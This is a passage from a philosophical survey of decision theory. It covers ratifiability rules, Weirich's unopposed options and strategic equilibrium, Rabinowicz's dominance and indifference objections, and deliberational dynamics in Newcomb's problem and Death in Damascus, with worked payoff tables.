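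Neuteboom accepts a result of this kind in an example by Frank Arntzenius. A perfect predictor puts €2 in box A and €1 in box B if it predicts that you will choose A, and €4 in A and €3 in B if it predicts that you will choose B. The lexical rule recommends A, the only ratifiable option. Neuteboom calls this irrational, because choosing B yields €3 and choosing A yields €2. But A contains €1 more than B whatever the prediction, so this is a small Newcomb's problem, and a two-boxer will take A.

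Neuteboom uses a different comparison when she discusses Gupta's case. She supposes that Paul smokes cigars, and asks whether abstaining would then be better for him. It would not, so cigars pass, and so do cigarettes. If we adopt this test, an option is second-order ratifiable when there is no incentive to switch from it to a first-order ratifiable option. Under the resulting rule, Susan should smoke and Paul should not press the button, and in Gupta's case we compare all three options by evidential value. But the rule now recommends box A in Arntzenius's example, contrary to Neuteboom's verdict.

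The revised test also checks only one switch ahead. Suppose the only incentive at A is to switch to B, the only incentive at B is to switch to C, and C is ratifiable. A passes the test because there is no incentive to switch directly from A to C, even though the chain of incentives from A ends at C. If A has a higher evidential value than C, the rule recommends A.

### Why an unratifiable option might become acceptable

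All these rules sometimes permit an option that the agent has an incentive to abandon. A lexical ratificationist can say that being unratifiable is a defect, and that when every option has it, the agent must choose the least bad one. But this does not explain why a ratifiable option worth one cent should outrank an unratifiable one worth a million dollars. If the agent may accept the defect when every option has it, it is unclear why a large enough gain could never justify accepting it when some option lacks it.

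There must also be a reason to rank unratifiable options by evidential value. The Psychopath Button does not provide one, because other rules give the same answer, such as choosing the option with the smallest incentive to switch. Paul would gain 90 by refraining if he supposes that he will press, but only 10 by pressing if he supposes that he will refrain, so under this rule he should refrain.

The two rules give different answers in Schwarz's case of the black and white boxes. Evidential value favours the black box by $1, but the incentive to switch from it is $999,998, compared with $999 for the white box. Schwarz notes that someone who opens the black box knows that an adviser who had looked inside would tell her to open the white one. He finds this choice as irrational as one-boxing. He thinks opening the white box is irrational too, so he would not accept the rule of the smallest incentive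 either.

Wedgwood gives a more general reason for using conditional probabilities, based on a comparison between choice and belief. Someone's evidence may make it almost certain that it is raining and that she does not believe it is raining, but it would still be irrational for her to believe both, because the combination would be false if she believed it. She should assess a proposition by how probable it is on the assumption that she believes it. Similarly, she should assess an option using the probabilities she would have if she chose it.

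This gives a ratificationist a reason to take the evidence from pressing seriously, but Wedgwood compares options only with their rivals in the same state, because he thinks comparing evidential values would lead to one-boxing. With two options, a natural measure is how much better or worse each is than the other if it is chosen. Pressing is 90 worse if Paul presses, and refraining is 10 worse if he refrains. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing is $1,000 worse and two-boxing is $1,000 better. The measure therefore favours refraining and two-boxing, without a separate rule for cases in which no option is ratifiable.

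With three options, the result depends on whether each option is compared with its best rival or with the average of its rivals. In Gupta's case with h at 2, cigars are 5 worse than their best rival but 10 better than the average of their two rivals. Abstaining is 2 better on either comparison. Comparing with the best rival therefore favours abstaining, while comparing with the average favours smoking.

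The procedure that removes options comes closer to explaining why a cycle matters. It removes one-boxing because a chain leads away from that option for good, and it retains not pressing the button because a chain leads back to that option. A ratificationist still has to explain why the prospect of returning to an option weakens the incentive to leave it. Weirich answers that pursuing an incentive is futile if doing so can lead the agent back to the option she left.

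## The view that pursuing incentives around a cycle is futile

In Matching Pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. Weirich (1998), in *Reasons and Incentives*, describes a player who wants a match, cannot decide by flipping the penny, and knows that his opponent can anticipate his choice by replicating his reasoning. If he supposes he will show heads, he expects the opponent to show tails, so he has an incentive to show tails instead. If he supposes he will show tails, he has an equally strong incentive to show heads.

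Weirich concludes that an incentive to switch is not always a sufficient reason to switch. The player's reason for preferring tails to heads cannot be sufficient, because he has a similar reason for preferring heads to tails. Weirich counts an incentive to leave an option against that option only if there is some point in pursuing the incentive, whereas a ratificationist counts every such incentive.

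Weirich has in mind "cognitive" rather than causal futility. The man in Damascus can travel to Aleppo, so pursuing his incentive to leave is not causally futile. It is cognitively futile because, when he supposes that he has switched, he again has an incentive to switch. Weirich says pursuing an incentive is futile in this way when it is part of a pattern of endless pursuit, as when each switch removes the grounds for the last incentive and produces a new one.

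This argument assumes that an agent has a rational choice in every situation and that a rational choice is self-supporting. Weirich states both assumptions in the *Preface* (1998) to the same book, *Equilibrium and Rationality*. If self-support meant ratifiability, they would contradict each other in Matching Pennies, where neither side of the coin is ratifiable. He keeps both by weakening the idea of self-support. A philosopher who doubts that every situation has a rational choice, as Gibbard does about his smoking case, has less reason to accept the weaker idea.

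### Paths and unopposed options

Weirich had worked out a precise test for futility twelve years earlier. The test in Weirich's 1986 paper depends on what he calls a path of weak improvement. This is a finite series of options in which each option after the first looks at least as good as the one before it, on the supposition that the agent chooses the one before it. A path can therefore go from X to Y whenever

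U_X(Y) ≥ U_X(X)

whereas an incentive to switch requires U_X(Y) to be strictly greater.

Option B opposes option A if there is an incentive to switch from A to B and no path leads from B back to A. An option is unopposed if no option opposes it. Every ratifiable option is unopposed, because there is no incentive to leave it. An unratifiable option is unopposed if a path leads back to it from every option that there is an incentive to switch to.

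Weirich proves that every finite problem has at least one unopposed option. His proof starts with any option, O₁. If nothing opposes O₁, the proof is done. Otherwise some option O₂ opposes it, which means that no path leads from O₂ to O₁. O₁ therefore cannot oppose O₂, because that would require an incentive to switch from O₂ to O₁, and a single such switch is a path.

Suppose that O₃ opposes O₂, so that no path leads from O₃ to O₂. No path leads from O₃ to O₁ either, because the agent could extend such a path to O₂ by switching from O₁. Neither O₁ nor O₂ can therefore oppose O₃. By the same reasoning, each later opponent must be an option that has not yet appeared. With n options, the agent therefore reaches an unopposed option after at most n − 1 steps.

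This result is stronger than any that ratificationism provides without mixed options. Weirich's test always leaves at least one option to choose, whereas Harper's rule recommends none to the man in Damascus when mixed options are unavailable.

### The two stages of the rule

The agent first discards every opposed option. She then chooses a remaining option A with the highest U_A(A), which is the value of A on the supposition that she chooses it.

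The first stage is causal, comparing options within one column of the table of conditional values. The second stage compares entries on the diagonal, as evidential theory does, so it reflects what each choice would indicate about the past.

Weirich reaches this combination by asking what makes a choice optimal. On the view he calls consequentialism, the agent holds the past fixed and compares what her options would cause. He objects that an option and an earlier disposition to choose it may each be optimal only if the other is. The two can then be optimal together, even if the option is not optimal given the disposition she actually has. On the view he calls holism, she compares whole lives by evaluating each option together with the disposition that would have produced it. He objects that this gives too little weight to what her options cause. He proposes a compromise in which she first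 tests each option by its consequences, given the past that goes with it, and then compares whole lives only among the options that pass.

To compare whole lives, the agent has to "backtrack". She imagines the world at a time before she had any disposition to make the choice she will make, adds the option, and works out how events would have led up to it. *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Weirich 1988) presents this as a new kind of expected utility that falls outside pure causal decision theory. Weirich adopts it because he thinks the evaluation of an option should not depend on a disposition the agent would have if and only if she chose that option. His reasons are not evidential.

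When the agent is certain that the predictor is right, an option's backtracking value is its payoff when the predictor expects it, which is also its evidential value. It is harder to say whether the two values always agree. Weirich admits that he has no full theory of which features of the past the agent should remove, and discusses only cases where he thinks the answer is fairly clear.

He tests the rule on Death in Damascus, the Nice Demon and the Shell Game. The table below adds three problems from earlier and uses the conditional values given there.

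| Problem | Unopposed options | Their values on the diagonal | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in Damascus | Stay, flee | 0.1, −0.9 | Stay |
| Nice Demon | First act, second act | 1, 2 | Second act |
| Shell Game | A, B, C | 0.1, 10, 20 | C |
| Newcomb | Two boxes | 11,000 | Two boxes |
| Smoking Lesion | Smoke | −29 | Smoke |
| Psychopath Button | Press, refrain | −90, 0 | Refrain |

In Death in Damascus, choosing either city gives the man an incentive to switch to the other. Neither city opposes the other, and he stays because he would lose one unit by travelling. In the Nice Demon, both acts are ratifiable and the second yields more. In the Shell Game, only A is ratifiable, since the incentive to leave B leads to C and the incentive to leave C leads back to B. All three shells still pass the first stage, so A gains no advantage from being ratifiable, and the agent takes C.

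In Newcomb's problem, one-boxing fails the first stage of Weirich's rule. The agent has an incentive to switch from one box to two, and if we suppose that the agent takes two, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less, so no path of incentives leads back to one-boxing. The same reasoning rules out abstaining in the Smoking Lesion. Weirich's rule therefore agrees with causal decision theory about these two problems and with Egan about the Psychopath Button.

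Weirich's second stage also differs from Harper's rule, which chooses among ratifiable options by their expected utility at the last moment of deliberation. Suppose an agent facing the Nice Demon is 90% confident just before choosing that she will do the first act. The first act then has a causal expected value of 0.9 and the second has 0.2, so Harper's rule recommends the first. Weirich objects that these figures are out of date once she decides, because her decision is new information. His rule recommends the second act, however confident she was that she would do the first. He grants that Harper's answer may be plausible when thinking takes time.

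Harper's and Weirich's rules differ more sharply when there is a small fee for using a chance device. With a fee of 1 in Harper's version of Death in Damascus, the even mixture is worth −51 and no option is ratifiable, so Harper's rule recommends nothing. But on the supposition that the man stays in Damascus, staying is worth −100 and the mixture is worth −51, so a path leads straight back to the mixture. The mixture is unopposed and has the highest value on the diagonal, so Weirich's rule recommends paying the fee.

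Schwarz accepts a ratifiability requirement but is unsure what to say about problems in which no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable. He wonders whether the right treatment of these problems would also give a reason to relax the requirement in general. Weirich's rule is one way to relax it, and it applies to such problems without a special clause as long as they are finite.

### Paths that can return but need not

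In the 1986 paper, an incentive is futile if it starts a path that *can* lead back to where it began. This condition is weaker than requiring that the pursuit never end. In Eells and Harper's three-option example, the chain of best replies from C goes to A and stops at B.

C is still unopposed under Weirich's definition because a path leads from A directly back to C. On the supposition of A, C is worth 2 and A is worth 1. B opposes A, so only B and C remain, and the agent chooses C because it is worth 4 on the diagonal and B is worth 3.

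Plain evidential theory also recommends C, but the argument from futility does not support this choice very well. The chain of incentives that starts at C is endless only if the agent keeps passing over B, the better of two improvements on A. If she takes B, she has no further incentive to pursue. Taking B therefore looks like an escape by the standard Weirich set out in 1998.

Paths can also return through a tie, and this can undo the rule's verdict on one-boxing. An example is the version of Newcomb's problem in which the second box contains its $1,000 only if the opaque box contains the million. Suppose the agent is certain that the forecast is right, as Weirich assumes in his own examples. If she supposes that she takes one box, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. If she supposes that she takes two, both boxes are empty and the options are equally good. A path of weak improvement therefore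 leads back from two-boxing to one-boxing. One-boxing is then unopposed, and it wins the second stage because it is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth nothing.

If the predictor is only 99% reliable, then on the supposition of two-boxing, two-boxing is worth $10,010 and one-boxing $10,000. The tie disappears, so two-boxing opposes one-boxing and the rule recommends two-boxing. It is hard to believe that the last 1% of reliability should matter so much to someone who gives priority to consequences. Weirich could avoid this by allowing only strict improvements in a path. His existence proof would still work, because the only single switches it uses are incentives.

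Ellery Eells criticised Weirich on other grounds. Weirich's *Decision Instability* (1985) proposed a form of ratificationism for causal theory, and Eells replied in the same journal with *Weirich on decision instability* (1985). Weirich reports that Eells presents a problem similar to the Shell Game in which Eells's intuition goes against the two-stage rule. Weirich answers that intuitions like those about the Shell Game support the rule in Eells's problem.

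This disagreement is hard to settle by intuition because much depends on the payoffs. In the original Shell Game, the ratifiable shell, A, contains 10 cents, and few people would take it over one worth $20. If A contained $19 instead, Weirich's rule would still recommend C for one more dollar. But an agent who takes C will be certain that B contains $200, whereas an agent who takes A will be certain that the other shells are empty. Someone who thinks ratifiability matters at all might well give up a dollar to make a ratifiable choice. The rule still recommends C because, once an option passes the first stage, the rule ignores whether it passed by being ratifiable or by belonging to a cycle.

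### A dominated option that the rule selects

Rabinowicz raises the most serious objection in *Stable and Retrievable Options*, where he argues that Weirich's requirement conflicts with dominance. The following table shows how this can happen. In this example, the predictor is certain to be right, and each column gives the payoffs it arranges when it expects the corresponding choice.

| Option under assessment | Supposing A | Supposing B | Supposing C |
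|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 11 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

B is worth 1 more than A in every column, so B dominates A and the agent has an incentive to switch from A to B. If she supposes that she will choose B, C looks better, by 5 to 1. If she supposes that she will choose C, C is worth nothing and A is worth 1. The path from B to C to A is a path of weak improvement, so B does not oppose A.

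All three options are unopposed. The values on the diagonal are 10, 1 and 0, and the rule recommends A. The agent knows that B would yield 1 more than A whatever the predictor expects, and she is just as certain of this after choosing A.

This cannot happen with only two options. If B dominates A, then B is also better than A on the supposition that B is chosen, and there is no third option through which a path could return to A. In the table, the path returns through C, even though C is the worst of the three on the diagonal and nobody proposes choosing it.

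A dominated option can also pass the first stage without doing harm. The toll road out of Damascus is unopposed because it forms a cycle of improvements with staying. But on the diagonal the road is worth −1.9 and staying is worth 0.1, so the man will stay. The rule selects a dominated option only when choosing it is unusually good news. In the table, choosing A is evidence for a column in which A is worth 10, and choosing B is evidence for one in which B is worth 1.

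An evidential theorist will choose A for this reason and can accept the result, since she also takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The result is harder for Weirich to accept, because he put a causal stage first to prevent good news from outweighing a certain loss, and here the good news still outweighs it.

One remedy is to allow only best replies in a path. If B dominates A, then for any supposed choice X,

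U_X(B) − U_X(A) = Σ_s P(s | X) [u(B, s) − u(A, s)]

Every difference in the square brackets is positive and the probabilities add up to 1, so the sum is positive. B's entry is higher than A's in every column, so A is never the best reply to anything, including itself. The agent therefore has an incentive to leave A, and she cannot return to it through any chain of best replies.

In the table, the best reply to A is B, the best reply to B is C, and the best reply to C is B, so the chain alternates between B and C and never returns to A. If the agent discards A and compares the other two on the diagonal, she chooses B. With a fixed rule for ties, this amended version of Weirich's rule is the same as removing every option that no arrow points to, since both keep only the ratifiable options and the members of cycles of best replies. It also recommends B in Eells and Harper's example and taking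 two boxes in the version of Newcomb's problem with a tie.

But the remedy also removes options that are never a best reply even though nothing dominates them. One is the even mixture that costs the man in Damascus a fee of 1, since one city or the other looks better than the mixture on every supposition. No arrow points to the mixture, so the amended rule discards it and leaves two cities worth −100 each. The original rule recommended the mixture, worth −51, because it allowed the man to return to it by an improvement that was not the largest. Each version gives an unattractive answer in one of these two problems.

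### Stability, indifference and "wishful acting"

Rabinowicz offers a different repair, based on degrees of stability. A fully stable option is a ratifiable one, while Weirich requires only weak stability. Rabinowicz defines moderate stability, which lies between the two, and proves that requiring it instead of weak stability removes the conflict with dominance. In the table above, A must therefore lack moderate stability, since otherwise the second stage would still select it.

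He thinks this repair is not enough, because every such requirement also conflicts with a condition he calls indifference. Under this condition, two acts are equally choiceworthy if, in every state of the world, they would lead to the same outcome.

In one example of the conflict, a machine has a red button and a green button, and pressing either releases whatever money is inside. A predictor that is certain to be right put $2 in the machine if it expected the agent to press red, and nothing otherwise. If she presses neither button, she receives $1 from another source.

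| Option under assessment | Supposing red | Supposing green | Supposing neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Green | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two buttons pay the same in every column, but Weirich's rule requires her to press red and forbids her to press green. Pressing red is ratifiable, while pressing green does not even pass Weirich's test. If she supposes that she will press green, pressing neither is worth $1 more. If she supposes that she will press neither, both buttons are worth less than the dollar she has, so no path of incentives leads back to pressing green.

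Rabinowicz charges that anyone who heeds a demand for stability, of any degree, engages in a form of "wishful acting". The example lends the charge some support. Pressing red does nothing for the agent that pressing green would not do, and its only advantage is what it would lead her to believe about whether the money is already in the machine.

A plain evidential theorist would press red too, since it has an evidential value of 2 and green has 0. She rejects both indifference and dominance, for the same reason. A causal theorist automatically satisfies both conditions, because if two acts have the same outcome in every state, their causal expected values are equal however probable the states are. The charge is most uncomfortable for philosophers in between, such as ratificationists and Weirich, who regard one-boxing as a mistake but still want a choice to support itself.

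Rabinowicz finds that a related requirement, which he calls retrievability, satisfies both dominance and indifference. Neither retrievability nor full stability implies the other, but each implies moderate stability.

Pressing green lacks weak stability, so it also lacks moderate stability and cannot be retrievable. Indifference then requires that pressing red not be retrievable either, even though it is fully stable. An agent who insists on a retrievable option can only press neither button and take the dollar. She will be certain that the machine is empty and that she chose correctly, but someone who pressed red will be equally certain that she chose correctly and will be a dollar richer than the agent who pressed neither.

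Weirich kept the demand for stability in his 1998 book, where he treats self-support as a condition on rational choice, though he describes the condition in terms of endless pursuit.

### Paths that never end

Weirich's existence proof relies on the agent running out of new options, so it fails for an indefinite progression. In the endless row of numbered boxes, a path can only move up to the next box. Box 8 therefore opposes box 7, box 9 opposes box 8, and so on. Since every box has an opponent, the 1986 rule permits none of them.

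Small changes to the arrangement change this verdict. If a million boxes form a circle, with box 1 following box 1,000,000, every path can return to its start and the agent may take any box. If they form a row that ends at box 1,000,000, that box is ratifiable and each of the others has an opponent, so she must take box 1,000,000. In all three arrangements, every box has an evidential value of 1 and she has the same incentive to leave box 7 for box 8.

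Weirich restricts his rule to finite problems because the principle of maximising expected utility is itself proposed only for them. But the reasoning behind the rule seems to apply to the endless row as well as to the circle, since in both the agent never reaches a box that she has no incentive to leave. The account in *Reasons and Incentives* fits this reasoning better, because it counts any endless pursuit of an incentive as futile, even one that never returns to an earlier box. On that account, no incentive in the endless row is sufficient, and she may take any box, as plain evidential theory allows.

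The argument from Matching Pennies, however, does not apply as easily to the endless row. In Matching Pennies, the player's reason for switching from heads to tails fails because he has a similar reason for switching back. In the endless row, someone who supposes that she will take box 8 has no reason to go back to box 7, which is then empty. Her pursuit is futile only because she always has a reason to move on to another box.

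The pursuit of incentives may not be futile just because it never ends. It is also endless in the row where box m is worth 1 − 1/m whatever the predictor expects. If endlessness made it futile, she could reasonably take box 1, which is worth nothing, when she knows that box 2 is worth 1/2. If the pursuit is not futile, she has a sufficient reason to leave every box, and no box is self-supporting. That would conflict with Weirich's assumption that an agent always has a rational choice.

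Dominance is again a problem for the view that every endless chain excuses the option where it starts. In the table of A, B and C, the chain of best replies from A goes to B and then alternates between C and B forever. An agent who leaves A therefore always has another incentive to pursue. But B looks better than A by 1 at every step, so the grounds for her original incentive remain.

A narrower account of futility might use this difference. It would count an incentive to switch from A to B as insufficient only if the chain is endless and includes some option that, when the agent supposes she will take it, makes B no longer look better than A. In Gallow's cycle of three boxes, an agent who supposes she will take box C expects A to be worth 70 and B to be worth −70, so she no longer has an incentive to switch from A to B. In the endless row, an agent who supposes she will take box 9 thinks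 boxes 7 and 8 are both empty, so box 8 no longer looks better than box 7. The dominance table has no such option, so the incentive to leave A would be sufficient. This account fits Weirich's example of an incentive that loses its grounds when the agent pursues it, but his proof does not show that every finite problem would still have an acceptable option.

### Strategic equilibrium

Weirich developed the idea of self-support mainly for games. A Nash equilibrium is a profile of strategies, one for each player, in which no player has an incentive to switch while the others keep to theirs. Matching Pennies has no such profile unless the players may randomise. If both show heads, the player who wants a mismatch would prefer tails. If he switches, the other player would prefer tails too. The first player would then prefer heads again, and so would the second, which returns them to two heads.

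In *Strategic Equilibrium*, Weirich (1998) replaces the absence of incentives with the absence of sufficient incentives. A strategy is strategically self-supporting if the agent has no sufficient incentive to switch, given that he adopts it. A strategic equilibrium is a profile in which every strategy has this property, given the whole profile. An incentive that is part of a futile pursuit does not upset the equilibrium.

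*Self-Supporting Strategies and Equilibria in Games* (Weirich 1999) repeats the idea's main advantage, that strategic equilibria exist in games without Nash equilibria. According to the *Preface*, every ideal game in normal form (described by a table of strategies and payoffs, without any order of moves) has a strategic equilibrium, given "certain mild restrictions". The existence claim is therefore conditional, like the proof for finite decision problems.

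Weirich does not claim that strategic equilibrium takes account of every reason. If a game has two equilibria and one is better, a player may have a sufficient reason to switch to his part in the better one, even though he has no sufficient incentive to leave his part in the worse one. The Nice Demon is a simple case of this. The agent has no incentive to leave the first act, and the only reason to choose the second is that it pays more when the demon expects it. In the 1986 rule, this reason comes from the second stage.

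The case for replacing Nash equilibrium depends on how often mixed strategies are unavailable, because every game with finitely many players and strategies has a Nash equilibrium if the players can mix. In *Collective Rationality*, a review of Weirich's 2010 book of the same name, Peterson doubts that mixed strategies are ever unavailable. On one common proposal, a player's mixed strategy only represents what the other players believe about him, so he needs no coin or die. Weirich replies that in a three-player game, two players may assign different probabilities to what the third will do, and then no single mixture represents the third player's strategy. Peterson suggests that agents might instead be able to make genuinely random choices without a device, even if nobody yet understands how.

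If Peterson is right, the player in Matching Pennies can adopt an even mixture and doesn't need the argument from futility, as long as his opponent cannot foresee the result. But choosing at random in one's head is no better than tossing a coin. A coin does not help the man in Damascus if Death can foresee the result, or the agent facing the endless row of boxes if the predictor cannot foresee it. An agent in either situation who wants her choice to support itself still needs a standard weaker than ratifiability, though not necessarily Weirich's.

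## The view that deliberation settles into a stable state of indecision

Skyrms models deliberation as a gradual change in an agent's confidence about what she will do, rather than as a chain of switches from one supposed choice to another. The agent works out how good each option looks, leans a little towards the better one, and treats her new leaning as evidence about the states. She then recalculates the values with her revised probabilities, and repeats the process until another round would change nothing. She is then in a deliberational equilibrium, where she may be certain of one option or still undecided because several options look equally good.

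### Convergence and oscillation in Death in Damascus

Suppose that the two cities are equally attractive, that survival is worth 1 and death 0, and that Death's prediction is certain to be right. Let x be the man's confidence that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death will be there is then also x, so going to Aleppo has a causal expected value of 1 − x and staying in Damascus has a value of x. Aleppo is ahead by 1 − 2x. If he changes his confidence in proportion to this lead, it becomes

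x′ = x + k(1 − 2x)

where k measures how strongly he responds. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides gives

x′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2k)(x − 1/2)

so each round multiplies the distance from 1/2 by 1 − 2k. The table shows what happens to a man who starts out 90% confident that he will go to Aleppo.

| k | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.756 | 0.705 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
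| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The process converges on 1/2 whenever k is between 0 and 1, although he overshoots on the way if k is above 1/2. When k is 1, he alternates between 0.9 and 0.1 forever. When k is above 1, his swings grow until he alternates between being certain of one city and being certain of the other, which is the same cycle that the chain of best replies produces.

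Armendt notes that if the man revises his confidence continuously, always towards the better option, he will reach equilibrium without oscillating. If he revises it in separate steps, he may oscillate, but he will still converge if his responses weaken suitably over time, and not too quickly. For example, if k is 1/4 in the first round, 1/16 in the second, 1/64 in the third and so on, a man who starts at 0.9 never gets below about 0.668.

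Whether the cycle lasts therefore depends on how the man deliberates as well as on the decision problem. Causal theory does not fix k, but someone who notices that he keeps alternating has a reason to lower it. He was leaning towards the better city because he took its current value as his best estimate of its final value, and he has now learned that this estimate is unreliable.

The equilibrium need not be at 1/2. In Khan's version, where the journey costs one unit and the appointment book is 99% reliable, the two options are equally good when the man's probability that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.45. This happens when he is about 44.9% confident that he will flee. (Khan gives 47.4%, but this does not follow from his payoffs.)

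All these figures are causal expected values. The evidential values do not depend on the man's leaning, so in Khan's version an evidential theorist becomes more and more confident that he will stay. Deliberation can change his ranking only if it also changes his conditional probabilities.

### The metatickle defence

Ellery Eells argued that deliberation does change them. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) introduces the idea with an agent in Newcomb's problem who feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the million is in the box. Once she knows whether she has the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money, so two-boxing has the higher evidential value.

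Few agents have such a tickle, but Eells thought that a sophisticated agent always has a "metatickle", which is a proposition T that describes her own beliefs and desires. His argument starts from some fact C about the agent that explains both her choice and the prediction. He assumes that C can affect what a rational agent does only by affecting her beliefs and desires. Given T, then, C makes no difference to the probability that she does A:

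P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C)

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so given T, her doing A is no evidence about C. If her act is linked to the state only through C, it follows that

P(s | A and T) = P(s | T)

and T screens off her act from the state. An agent who knows T will therefore find that evidential and causal expected value agree, and she will take both boxes.

Jeffrey proposed a version without a common cause. An agent acts on the beliefs and desires she has at the end of deliberation, and he held that once she knows what these are, her act provides no further evidence. Huttegger objects that neither Eells nor Jeffrey explained how deliberation would give her this knowledge.

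### How an evidential deliberator can get stuck

Skyrms tried to model the process with an agent who leans towards whichever option currently has the higher evidential value and learns about her own attitudes as she makes up her mind. The difference between her probabilities for the million given one-boxing and given two-boxing therefore shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about either choice.

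Let y be her confidence that she will take both boxes, and suppose for illustration that this difference is 3.92y(1 − y). When she is evenly undecided, it is 0.98, as it would be with a 99% reliable predictor. One-boxing has the higher evidential value as long as the difference is more than 0.001, which is just enough to make up for the lost $1,000. She therefore leans towards one box until y has fallen to about 0.000255. If y fell any further, two-boxing would have the higher value and she would lean towards both boxes. Her confidence that she will take one box therefore settles at about 99.97% and never reaches certainty.

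She would end up certain of two-boxing only if she started out more than 99.97% confident of it. From almost any other starting point, she ends in a state that Skyrms describes as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". The two options are then tied, so evidential theory arguably permits either, whereas causal theory forbids one-boxing. According to Huttegger, the difficulty is that deliberation may never reach the end state that Eells and Jeffrey had in mind.

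Eells replied with a model in which the agent also feels some urgency to act and so avoids states of indecision as deliberation goes on. Huttegger objects that this is a new decision theory, because evidential theory does not allow for an attitude to delay that is separate from the agent's preferences. He also doubts that urgency alone would push the agent towards taking two boxes rather than one.

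### Letting the correlation fade

Huttegger's own solution separates what the agent learns about herself from how close she is to a decision. He keeps the rule that she leans towards the option with the higher evidential value. But he assumes that her two conditional probabilities for the million move towards each other throughout deliberation, even if she remains undecided, and stay equal once they meet.

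Suppose the difference between them starts at 0.98 and halves in each round. After nine rounds it is about 0.0019, so she is still leaning towards one-boxing. After ten it is just under 0.001, and two-boxing has the higher expected value. Unless she has already become completely certain of one-boxing, she starts to lean towards two-boxing. Its advantage approaches $1,000 as the correlation disappears, and she becomes certain that she will take both boxes.

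In Skyrms's model, the agent stops deliberating when the two options are tied because nothing remains to change the conditional probabilities. Huttegger asks why a sophisticated agent would stop there, since the remaining correlation shows that she may still have something to learn about herself. Even if she did stop, the tie would be fragile in Huttegger's model, because a slight further weakening of the correlation would put two-boxing ahead and she would start deliberating again.

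In the simplest version of the model, she ends up certain that she will two-box but thinks the million is as likely to be there as not. Huttegger traces this odd result to his simplifying assumption that the two conditional probabilities add up to 1. Without this assumption, she can end up certain that the opaque box is empty.

Evidential and causal decision theory therefore give the same advice if the agent learns enough about her own attitudes. Those attitudes need not be a perfect guide to the prediction, but with the usual payoffs they have to come very close. If she still thinks that the million is 50.1% likely given one-boxing and 49.9% likely given two-boxing, one-boxing has the higher evidential value.

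Huttegger accepts that the correlation may not fade this far. He does not call it irrational for an agent to believe that the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she cannot discover by reflection. But such an agent does not see herself as acting with what he calls integrity, which means choosing based only on her probabilities, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts as correct. He regards cases of integrity as the most natural setting for decision theory.

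A one-boxer can reply that Newcomb's problem, as many people understand it, is not one of these cases. Neal's formulation keeps the predictor's reliability fixed, which rules out the fading correlation that Huttegger's result depends on. Huttegger has shown how some agents who face a predictor can come to agree with causal theory, but a one-boxer may say that these agents no longer face the original problem.

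The philosopher David Lewis raised a different objection. He granted that a fully rational agent with complete self-knowledge could not face a Newcomb problem, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Sobel points out that Eells himself wanted a theory that less sophisticated agents could use. Huttegger answers that causal decision theory is also demanding, since an agent has to weigh all the relevant causal relationships. He wants to compare the best version of each theory, and treats the question of who could follow them as separate.

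### Sobel's objection from problems without dominance

Sobel argues that metatickles can make the two theories agree on the wrong act. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better whatever the agent believes about the money, so two-boxing has the higher evidential value once her choice is no longer evidence about the money. But many problems have no dominant option. In the cinema example, the man is nearly sure that the popcorn has sold out, but his going to get some would be strong evidence that it has not.

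Suppose going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −10 if there is none, while staying is worth −5 if there is popcorn and 0 if there is none. The agent's probability that there is popcorn is 0.99 given that he goes and 0.01 given that he stays. Going then has an evidential expected value of 9.8, and staying has one of −0.05. He begins 1% confident that he will go, so his overall probability for popcorn is about 0.02, and going has a causal expected value of about −9.6. Causal decision theory and Sobel both tell him to stay.

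If he deliberates as an evidential theorist, he leans towards going, and as he does, he becomes more confident that there is popcorn. Suppose his choice stops being evidence only when he is almost certain he will go. By then he is about 99% sure of the popcorn whatever he does, and both theories recommend going. A causal theorist who started with the same beliefs would have leaned further towards staying in his seat.

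Huttegger's model does not remove this difficulty. Once the correlation has disappeared, going is better only if the man's probability for popcorn is above 0.4. The act he ends up with therefore depends on his probability for popcorn when his choice stops being evidence, which depends on how fast the correlation fades.

### Whether the theories converge in Damascus

Khan finds that the course of deliberation also matters in Death in Damascus. Let a be the man's probability that Death will be in Aleppo given that he stays, and b the same probability given that he flees. With Khan's payoffs,

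V(stay) = 10a and V(flee) = 9 − 10b

so staying is better when a + b is more than 0.9, and fleeing is better when it is less. Khan calls the set of belief states in which the sum is exactly 0.9 the plane of indifference. If the appointment book is 99% reliable, a is 0.01 and b is 0.99, so their sum is 1 and the man leans towards staying.

Deliberation now moves a and b toward each other. Khan thinks they plausibly move at the same rate, since each reflects Death's reliability and the man has no reason to trust one more than the other. If so, their sum remains 1, both end up at 0.5, and the man becomes certain that he will stay. If the book had been less reliable about people who flee, so that b was 0.85, the sum would have remained 0.86 and he would have become certain that he would flee. He does not reach the causal theorist's state of indecision in either case.

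In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the agent is indifferent when the *difference* between her conditional probabilities is 0.001. This difference shrinks as the probabilities move together, whatever path they take, so she eventually prefers two-boxing.

Khan identifies two further conditions that would lead the man in Damascus to the causal equilibrium. The man's conditional probabilities must not take the shortest path towards each other, and his leaning and the correlation must change at exactly the right relative speeds. Otherwise his choice will stop being evidence when his confidence is too high or too low. The only exception is a man who starts with exactly the right confidence and with a + b at 0.9, and his leaning does not change at all during deliberation. Khan considers these conditions questionable and the resulting agreement forced.

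There are other natural paths besides Khan's shortest path, but they do not help much. Suppose the man starts 20% confident that he will flee, so his overall probability that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.206. If a and b both move to 0.206 before his confidence changes much, fleeing is worth 6.94 and staying 2.06, and he becomes certain that he will flee. On Khan's path, the same starting beliefs would lead him to become certain that he will stay.

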